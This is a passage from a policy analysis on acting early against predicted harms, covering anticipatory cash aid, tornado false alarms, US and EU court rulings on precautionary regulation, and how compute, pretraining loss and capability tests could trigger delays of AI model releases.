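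Trials elsewhere had similar results, except on cost. In north-east Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, randomly assigned households to receive cash before or after the 2022 flood season. Those paid beforehand took more precautions, invested more in productive assets and relied less on harmful ways of coping. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefits of early payment, because floods and poor access delayed the later payment by about two months, to early November, and the final survey followed in December, according to the organisation's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*. Early payment cost more to deliver, at $695 per household compared with $598, according to the *Livelihoods Cost-Effectiveness Brief* (2023). In Bangladesh, by contrast, the 2020 operation reportedly cost half as much to run as the one in 2019.

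Droughts leave more time to act. Niger's government watches a satellite-based index of whether crops have had enough water. The World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash* explains that payments start if the index falls 10% below its long-term median at the end of the growing season, three to five months earlier than ordinary aid. By then the harvest has already failed, but the hunger is still months away. *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Niger in which large payments before the lean season left people better off, both before and during that season, than the usual payments midway through it, though again the difference did not last.

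The exception is an earlier trial in Niger, by Sibson, Grijalva‐Eternod and colleagues (2018). They started monthly payments in April instead of June in half of 20 groups of villages and kept the total at £144 per household. Families paid earlier had more to eat in April and May, but their children were just as likely to be acutely malnourished by the autumn (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.55). Malaria and fever had risen by then, which may explain why. The earlier payments began on a fixed date, not in response to a forecast, so the trial did not test a trigger. It does show that a measure can arrive in time and still fail because it addresses only one cause of the harm.

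### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters give elected governments a reason to do more to prepare for disasters. They combined presidential election results for American counties from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and of federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief consisted mostly of direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness included flood protection and earthquake planning. They removed national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county that always votes Republican doesn't distort the result.

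Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but they detected no effect of spending on preparedness. Doubling relief payments increased the party's vote share by about half a percentage point. When they left out each election in turn, four of the five estimates for preparedness spending were slightly negative, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

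The federal government spent accordingly. These are the amounts per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars and without grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism:

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1% more was associated with about 0.13% less damage, or 0.11% after they adjusted for earlier damage and relief. The adjustment matters because money tends to go to places that have just had a disaster, which would probably have had less damage next time anyway. Because annual damage averaged $16.5 billion and annual preparedness spending only $195 million, even these small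 percentages mean a large return. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

The $15 figure comes from a period when the government spent very little on prevention and presumably left some good projects unfunded. The return would probably fall if spending rose tenfold, though people often quote the figure as if it applied to any amount. The figure also covers floods and storms that return to the same places, where engineers know what to build.

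Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge the finding about voters more directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They point out that election results measure what voters reward, not what they want. In their two large national surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more prevention, even at the expense of relief, other programmes or lower taxes. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who had spent on prevention over those who had spent on relief. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as others.

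Both results can be true. Survey respondents learn what a candidate has done, whereas few voters hear about a new culvert. They do hear about relief, because it follows an event already in the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes that has little reason to publicise prevention, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it. This explanation is more hopeful than the idea that voters are short-sighted, because publicity is easier to change than human nature. However, survey answers about imaginary candidates are weaker evidence than votes.

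### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

About three out of four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Forecasters have long worried that false alarms will lead people to stop taking shelter, and tornadoes are common enough for researchers to test whether this happens.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that, with other conditions held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect was about as large as that of the warning's lead time, so they concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting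 more false alarms, or by issuing fewer to avoid them.

Simmons and Sutter's study is strong evidence that something is wrong in places with many false alarms, but weaker evidence of the cause. They counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Areas where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous in ways that their statistical controls missed.

Surveys get closer to behaviour, but they disagree about whether the actual false-alarm rate predicts how people respond to warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports on four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their impression of the false-alarm rate was unrelated to the actual rate in their county. The actual rate also didn't predict whether they said they would take shelter. People who believed that false alarms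 were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. Other survey research also found that people misjudge their county's rate, but that the actual rate does predict how they respond to a warning. Part of the difficulty is that people define a false alarm differently. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, some residents may consider the warning a false alarm while others may not.

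Someone setting a threshold should probably assume that false alarms make later warnings less effective, but not that the effect is severe. Even a moderate effect can matter. In the earlier example of 100 technologies, the looser threshold was cheaper, but it would no longer be if the extra false alarms meant that early action prevented less than about 48% of the loss instead of 60%.

### Officials and rules agreed in advance

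Unlike residents, who decide only for themselves, officials who act on a forecast spend public money and may have to defend the decision afterwards. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested a fairly similar situation. Volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did nothing and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them and sometimes gave false alarms. A slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. This is evidence against the practice of those officials in the swine flu programme who took pride in never giving a probability, although the volunteers did not have to answer to a minister.

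The cash programmes offer some evidence on rules agreed in advance. WFP paid much sooner in 2020 than in 2019, but the trigger rule was one of several changes, including money set aside in advance and mobile wallets. Comparing two floods cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rule.

The randomised trials also don't show whether a rule changes an agency's decision, because they varied the date of payment but not the rule. They show that early money helps once an agency has decided to send it. To test whether a rule matters, researchers would have to compare officials bound by one with officials who see the same forecast but are free to choose.

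Advance agreement also does not prevent delays after the decision. Niger's trigger was first met in November 2021, but payments did not begin until March 2022. In Nigeria, high water delayed a payment that the organisers had planned well ahead.

### What carries over to AI

Cash aid wastes unusually little when a flood warning is wrong, because poor families can use the money even if the river stays low. By contrast, holding back a harmless AI model for three months brings almost no benefit to make up for the delay. The closest equivalents in AI are precautions that are worth having even when the warning is wrong, such as better protection against theft of a model's weights.

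The two-stage trigger is easier to copy. On the Jamuna, an uncertain forecast was enough to start the phone calls, but WFP waited for a firmer one before spending the money. An AI regulator could book outside testers and draft an order after a weak signal, then issue the order only if a stronger signal followed. This would shorten the response time without restricting anyone on weak evidence.

Forecasts of AI catastrophes are much harder to score than forecasts of floods or tornadoes. The Jamuna floods often enough for forecasters to compare their predictions with the water level, and the United States has enough tornadoes to calculate how many warnings are false. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for a compute threshold, because the catastrophes it is meant to warn of have not happened. A regulator could score its forecasts of more frequent events, for example by checking whether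 it predicted when a model would first pass a particular test or how often criminals would use AI to break into computers. A good record on these forecasts would suggest that its forecasters understand the pace of AI, but it would not show that they had chosen the right threshold.

The mild reaction to false alarms in some of the tornado surveys may not carry over to AI regulation either. Residents of the south-eastern states hardly know how often their warnings are wrong, whereas a handful of AI companies would know exactly how often a regulator had stopped a harmless model, and they employ lobbyists to tell legislators about it.

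Researchers can more easily study whether officials would keep to a rule, since that doesn't require a catastrophe. They could give the same mock test results to two groups of officials, one of which had committed beforehand to act at a stated level, and compare whether and how quickly each group acted.

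## What courts require before a regulator may act on a prediction

Courts can rule against an official who follows a rule agreed in advance, and they can strike down the rule itself. American and European courts let regulators act before anyone suffers harm, but the amount of evidence they require depends largely on how the legislature worded the regulator's powers, as two American cases about toxic chemicals show.

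### Leaded petrol and benzene

In 1970 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The main target was lead, which refiners had added to petrol since 1923. Lead is poisonous in high doses, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint, so the harm from exhaust fumes was very hard to isolate. In 1973 the EPA concluded that the fumes posed a significant risk, especially to city children. It ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon.

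*Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) is probably the best-known American ruling on predicted harm. Manufacturers challenged the agency's limits on lead in gasoline, arguing that it needed proof of actual harm, or at least had to show that harm was probable. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the limits aside, but the full court upheld them by five votes to four.

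Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unharmed, so a law against endangerment must let regulators act before harm occurs. He refused to set a minimum probability of harm because danger depends on both likelihood and severity. Either a small risk of great harm or a large risk of lesser harm can justify a rule. This reasoning resembles the break-even calculation, although the judges assigned no numbers. The EPA could rely on trends, preliminary data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". It had published three reviews of the health evidence, the last of which discussed studies on both sides.

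The statute's exact wording mattered a great deal. Another section of the same Act covered pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, and the judges read that phrase as requiring proof of actual harm. They also noted that the House of Representatives had wanted the EPA to make "specific findings" before acting, whereas the final law required it only to consider the evidence. Even with such favourable wording, the vote was close. ELR's *Precautionary Controls*, a commentary from the time, took the narrow margin as a sign of how much trouble judges have with decisions about the future.

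The process was also slow, taking more than five years, nearly half of that in court. The EPA gave notice in January 1971 that it was considering limits, issued them in November 1973 and won in March 1976.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, fared worse in court over its limit on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence of harm at 10. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected that estimate without producing its own.

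In the Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, five of the nine justices voted against OSHA's new benzene limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them, held that OSHA first had to find that existing exposures posed a significant risk. The fifth, William Rehnquist, thought Congress had unconstitutionally left its own decision to the agency.

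In a passage that only two other justices joined, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist. That is much easier to show than that harm itself is more likely than not. He suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could count as significant, while one in a billion clearly could not. The agency didn't have to wait for deaths, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

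This distinction works better for chemicals than for AI. A one-in-a-thousand risk from a chemical means that about one worker in a thousand will die, and researchers can estimate it from the health of earlier workers. If forecasters give a 5% chance that a particular AI model is dangerous, its developer can reply that there is probably no danger. Under the statute in *Ethyl*, a judge could weigh the 5% against the severity of the harm, but under the statute Stevens interpreted, a judge might decide that the regulator had failed to prove a significant risk.

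No one challenged the part of the benzene rule that required employers to measure exposure every quarter and offer medical examinations once exposure reached 0.5 parts per million, half the new limit. Stevens approved of such monitoring because it would show whether OSHA had set the limit too high. A mild duty at a low threshold is apparently easier to defend than a restriction, and the same is true of AI testing and reporting duties.

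### Deference to scientific predictions

Once a statute allows an agency to act on a prediction, judges rarely question the science. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume permanently buried nuclear waste would never leak. The commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain. Its staff had estimated, for example, that a meteor large enough to damage a burial site would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years.

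All eight justices who took part upheld the assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. She also relied on the assumption's limited purpose, on cautious estimates elsewhere in the same calculation, and on the commission's openness about what it didn't know. The justices checked the commission's reasoning but left it to judge the accuracy of the prediction. More than 40 years later, the United States has no permanent burial site for waste from its nuclear power plants.

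The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. Its 3,600-page environmental review did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause, partly because those effects were speculative. The D.C. Circuit found the review inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should accept an agency's choices about what to study if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether this is a new standard or a clarification of the old one. The statute in the case only requires agencies to study environmental effects, so the ruling may matter less for orders that restrict a company.

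In both cases the agency was permitting something, and its opponents wanted it to take a danger more seriously. The same deference should help an agency that acts early on a prediction of harm, since judges apply the same general test of whether a decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. But the rulings don't require an agency to act early, and the deference also protects one that sees worrying test results and decides to do nothing.

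### Who decides what the statute means

Deference to an agency's predictions is separate from deference to its reading of the law. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), ruling that judges must find the best reading for themselves. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions, still requires judges to review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially.

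Suppose a statute lets a regulator delay "dangerous" AI models. Whether a model that helps people write malicious software counts as "dangerous" is partly a legal question, which judges would answer themselves. But they would mostly defer to the regulator's prediction about whether a given model will be able to help people do this in three months. The legal question could easily decide the case, because it includes how likely the harm has to be.

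*Ethyl* is probably still good law after this change. The judges in 1976 gave the EPA's reading "great deference", but they also concluded that it was correct. Congress wrote much the same idea into the Clean Air Act in 1977, allowing regulation of pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

Congress can also let an agency define a term. Roberts cited a nuclear safety law under which companies must report any defect that "could create a substantial safety hazard", as the commission's own regulations define it. An AI statute could let an agency define "dangerous capability" in the same way. The constitutional limits on such delegation remain loose. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a telephone subsidy programme in which the Federal Communications Commission works out how much companies must pay. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and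 Pepson, 2026) lists several questions that *Loper Bright* left open, including how much weight an agency's view should still carry.

### Old statutes and major questions

A regulator without an AI statute might try to use an older law, but this is risky under the major questions doctrine. Judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political significance. Justice Stevens reasoned similarly in the earlier Benzene case, where he would not assume without a "clear mandate" that Congress had given OSHA such power over industry. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the FDA could not use the 1938 drug law to regulate cigarettes. In January 2022 it blocked an OSHA emergency rule that would have required vaccination or weekly tests for about 84 million workers, and that June it rejected an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from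 coal.

The most recent example is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 law on economic emergencies, which allows the president to "regulate" imports. The Court held that this law does not authorise tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The vote was six to three, but according to HULR's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a student law review article, only three justices joined the part of the opinion about the major questions doctrine. The other three in the majority reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. An agency that relies on a broad reading of an old law can therefore lose even before judges who don't favour the doctrine.

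For AI, the outcome in court depends largely on how far the agency goes. A general halt to training large models under a workplace or consumer safety law would very likely fail. A short delay of one product is a smaller step, but a company with billions of dollars at stake would certainly argue that it raises a major question. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models in June 2026, are a closer fit because Congress wrote them for sensitive technology.

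### Whether model weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, could limit even a clear AI statute. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections either way. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Supreme Court's rulings leave the government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download.

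The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001 a third court agreed that code is speech, but let the government restrict a program for unlocking DVDs because of what the program did. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve a substantial interest unrelated to the ideas expressed and to burden no more speech than necessary.

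Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, because hardly anyone can read billions of numbers as a message. But researchers do study and modify weights, and a developer could argue that a regulator who objects to a model's answers about pathogens is objecting to the content of those answers. Judges will probably accept regulation of what the weights do, but they have little to guide them. If a company runs a model on its own servers and never publishes the weights, the dispute would be about the model's answers rather than its weights.

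A delay would raise a particular difficulty because American courts are most suspicious of orders that stop speech before publication. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban and bear the burden of proof there. It also required a prompt ruling from the court. If weights count as speech, a 90-day order without such safeguards would be hard to defend in court. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

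The Supreme Court's TikTok ruling of January 2025 is more encouraging for regulators. Congress had required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating in the United States, fearing that China could collect data on about 170 million American users. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and unanimously upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. The government had to show only that it was reasonable to infer that China might take the data, not that it had already done so. But the justices were deferring to Congress on national security, and courts might defer less to a regulator acting alone.

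### The precautionary principle in Europe

European law is more explicit about why regulators may act under uncertainty. The leading judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making related medicines ineffective. Denmark banned the additive in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish evidence and found no immediate risk to public health, but the Council, which represents the member governments, banned it across the EU that December. Pfizer, the world's only producer, sued.

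The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, ruled for the Council. It held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. They may act if the scientific data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk, even without proving it. Experts assess the risk, and politicians decide how much of it is acceptable, though they may not insist on zero risk. The Council could disagree with its own committee if it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. It had drawn on parts of the committee's report and on work by other expert bodies. The judges also considered whether the ban was proportionate to its aim.

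In a parallel case about another antibiotic, the same court upheld a ban even though the authorities had not consulted the committee about it. The judges said skipping the consultation was acceptable only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity. A regulator that needs to act quickly could rely on that exception, but not routinely.

Pfizer also asked the court to suspend the ban until it had ruled, but the court's president refused, so the ban remained in force through more than three years of litigation. In 1977, by contrast, an appeals court blocked an earlier, emergency version of OSHA's benzene limit two days before it was due to take effect.

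### A worked example: a 90-day delay

Suppose a regulator believes a model scoring at least 60 out of 100 on a certain test could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Three versions of a model in training, tested a month apart, score 30, 38 and 46. At that pace, the score would reach 62 in two months, when the company plans to publish the weights. Progress may slow, so the regulator's forecasters give a 40% chance that the published model will reach 60. The regulator orders a 90-day delay for more tests.

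| | American statute worded like the one in *Ethyl* | American statute worded like the one in the Benzene case | EU law after *Pfizer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required level of risk | A danger, judged by likelihood and severity together | A significant risk, which must be more likely than not | A risk that scientific data adequately support |
| Is a 40% forecast enough? | Probably, if the possible harm is mass death | Uncertain | Probably, if the test itself is sound |
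| Most important evidence | A reasoned link from the scores to the danger | An estimate of the risk from publishing the model | An independent expert assessment |
| Likely objection | Three scores are too few for a trend | The model will probably stay below 60 | A shorter delay or added safeguards would be enough |

Under any of these laws, the regulator would need to put the test results on file, explain why 60 is the right level, and say why it expects the scores to keep rising. It should also state how uncertain it is, since candour helped the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It would also have to answer the company's objections and explain why a milder measure, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data, would not work.

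The Benzene standard is the hardest to meet. The regulator's best argument is that a 40% chance of giving novices such help is itself a significant risk, far above one in a thousand. The company would reply that the model will more likely than not fall short of 60. Another month of testing might settle this, but it would use half the lead time. An order that cited only the model's size and a general belief that larger models are dangerous would probably fail under all three laws.

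The first hearing on such a short order may matter more than the final judgment. If a judge suspends the delay in the first week, the company can publish the weights, and the regulator cannot recall them even if it later wins the case. If the judge leaves the order in place, the 90 days will probably end before any final ruling.

### What the statute has to say

An order based on a forecast can survive in an American court only if a statute names AI models and expressly allows a regulator to delay their release. Such a statute largely answers the major questions objection. It should let the regulator act when it reasonably expects a danger, given how severe the harm would be, and should say that the harm need not be more likely than not. Otherwise judges will choose the standard of proof. The statute should also let the regulator define dangerous capabilities in its own rules. Because of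 the First Amendment, the order needs a short time limit and quick review by a judge, with the burden of proof on the regulator.

Congress could instead make the prediction itself. If a statute requires a 90-day delay for any model that scores 60 on a named test, the regulator only has to prove the score, and a judge has no agency forecast to review. The rule could still face a constitutional challenge, but judges usually give Congress's predictions more weight than an agency's. Only Congress could change the number or the test, however, and both may soon be out of date in a fast-moving field.

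In Europe the main legal requirements are a scientific assessment and a proportionate measure. A statute can help regulators meet these requirements by setting a date for reviewing each order and by appointing the experts in advance, so that the regulator doesn't have to assemble a committee after the warning arrives.

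## How much warning compute and capability measures give

To defend a delay in court, a regulator has to point to a measurement and explain what it predicts. For AI, the main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, and how it scores on tests. A good indicator is available early and tracks the danger, and someone outside the company can check it. No current indicator meets all three criteria, and evidence from 2026 has weakened the case for compute in particular.

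### Training compute

Regulators in the United States and the European Union were already using compute thresholds when Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute as the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve regulatory attention. Calculating training compute requires only the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. An Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. The developer can calculate the total before training begins, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold usually gets a worse model. Because chips are expensive, small developers stay below the threshold.

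Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute only as an initial filter. A company whose compute use crossed the threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needed. The two-stage flood trigger in Bangladesh worked similarly.

At the time, the compute used in the largest training runs was quadrupling every year. At that rate, leading developers take about 20 months to get from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, longer than even the slower regulator in the earlier hypothetical needed to respond. But this assumes that a dangerous model will always take 10^26 FLOP to train, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

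*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed to match a given model falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train could be matched with 10^25 after about 15 months (12 × log 10 / log 6) and with less than 3 × 10^24 after two years. If the compute used in the largest runs also keeps quadrupling each year, the combined gain is 24-fold a year, and the 20 months of warning shrink to less than nine.

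In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan (2026) added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after the first stage. Another commenter replied that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most". Still, a 10^26 threshold would not have alerted a regulator to several models that were among the best in the world.

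I would expect such a threshold to do worst with followers. -

The first company to build a dangerous model will probably use enough compute to exceed the threshold, while one that copies the result 15 months later with a tenth of the compute will not. To keep covering models of the same ability, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by a factor of six every year, and each cut would bring more developers under the rules. backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about international agreements, many of which rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If a frontier model can be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train one.

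Developers also improve models in ways that a count of training operations measures poorly or misses. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Heim and Koessler advised leaving such later training out of the count because, at the time, it usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14%. That advice is now outdated because reinforcement learning explains much of the difference between models.

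Computation at the time of use can also make a model more capable. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of five, and a program can recognise a correct answer. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, without further training. With a web browser and a place to run code, the same model can also do things it can't do by writing text alone. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26.

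The best defense of compute thresholds is that a first screen doesn't have to be accurate. A university group that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP is clearly exempt without any testing, because it is a thousand times below the European Union's threshold. At sixfold a year, however, efficiency gains would make up that difference in less than four years. Compute remains a reasonable way to decide whom to exempt, provided that the law lets someone revise the threshold and also covers models that score high on capability tests despite a small training run.

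### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so it reflects what the training achieved rather than what went into it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. They do this for every token in a test text and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. This average is also called log-perplexity.

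In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure. In the central passage, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross the first one until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

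This is an if-then commitment that uses loss as its indicator. A developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and most tests. Kaplan, who has doubts about the proposal, agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The figures also show how much warning time can shrink when progress speeds up. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February, roughly seven times as fast. Suppose a regulator in 2025 had set a warning level 0.05 above the level it considered dangerous. It would have about 27 months of warning at the old rate but less than four at the new one.

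Some people doubt that the new rate will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test text was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The catch-up explanation seems plausible, but even if it is correct, the regulator with the 27-month plan would still have been unprepared.

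Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Loss can't capture that difference because it measures how well a model predicts one token at a time.

Kaplan's main objection is similar. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ a great deal in what they can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his examples, which use Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests:

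| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss also changed little over a longer period, between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. A regulator watching only loss would have missed most of the progress during that time.

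Kaplan also argues that a company could shift its loss figure by changing how it trains a model or formats the test, and that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds Anthropic's concern that companies would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.8, dividing the word into two tokens gives 0.9 per token, and three gives 0.6. An auditor could fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. But each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare only how steeply the curves fall.

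Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared test text. They worry more about cheating. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick but would have to read the training code to find a subtler one. They also expect unused training methods to accumulate under a limit, available to anyone who breaks the limit or gets around it by theft.

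They would adopt the limit anyway, because they think it would still slow development and developers could amend it later. That reasoning is fair for a voluntary standard among companies that want it to work. Loss would be weaker as a legal trigger, because the company controls the number and has a strong incentive to adjust it. It seems more useful as an early signal that testers should get ready.

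### Capability tests

METR runs the best-known series of capability tests. Its researchers give a model tasks, mostly in software and research, and record or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

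That interval is wide enough to matter to anyone setting a deadline. The upper end is 4.3 times the lower end, a difference of about two doublings. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, so the uncertainty about this one model equals about nine months of progress.

The growth rate itself depends on which years go into the estimate. Suppose a regulator treats a horizon of 8 hours as a warning and 64 hours as dangerous, which is three doublings later:

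| Models included | Doubling time | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 19 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 13 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 9 months |

A regulator that needs 15 months to respond would be in time on the first line and late on the other two. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

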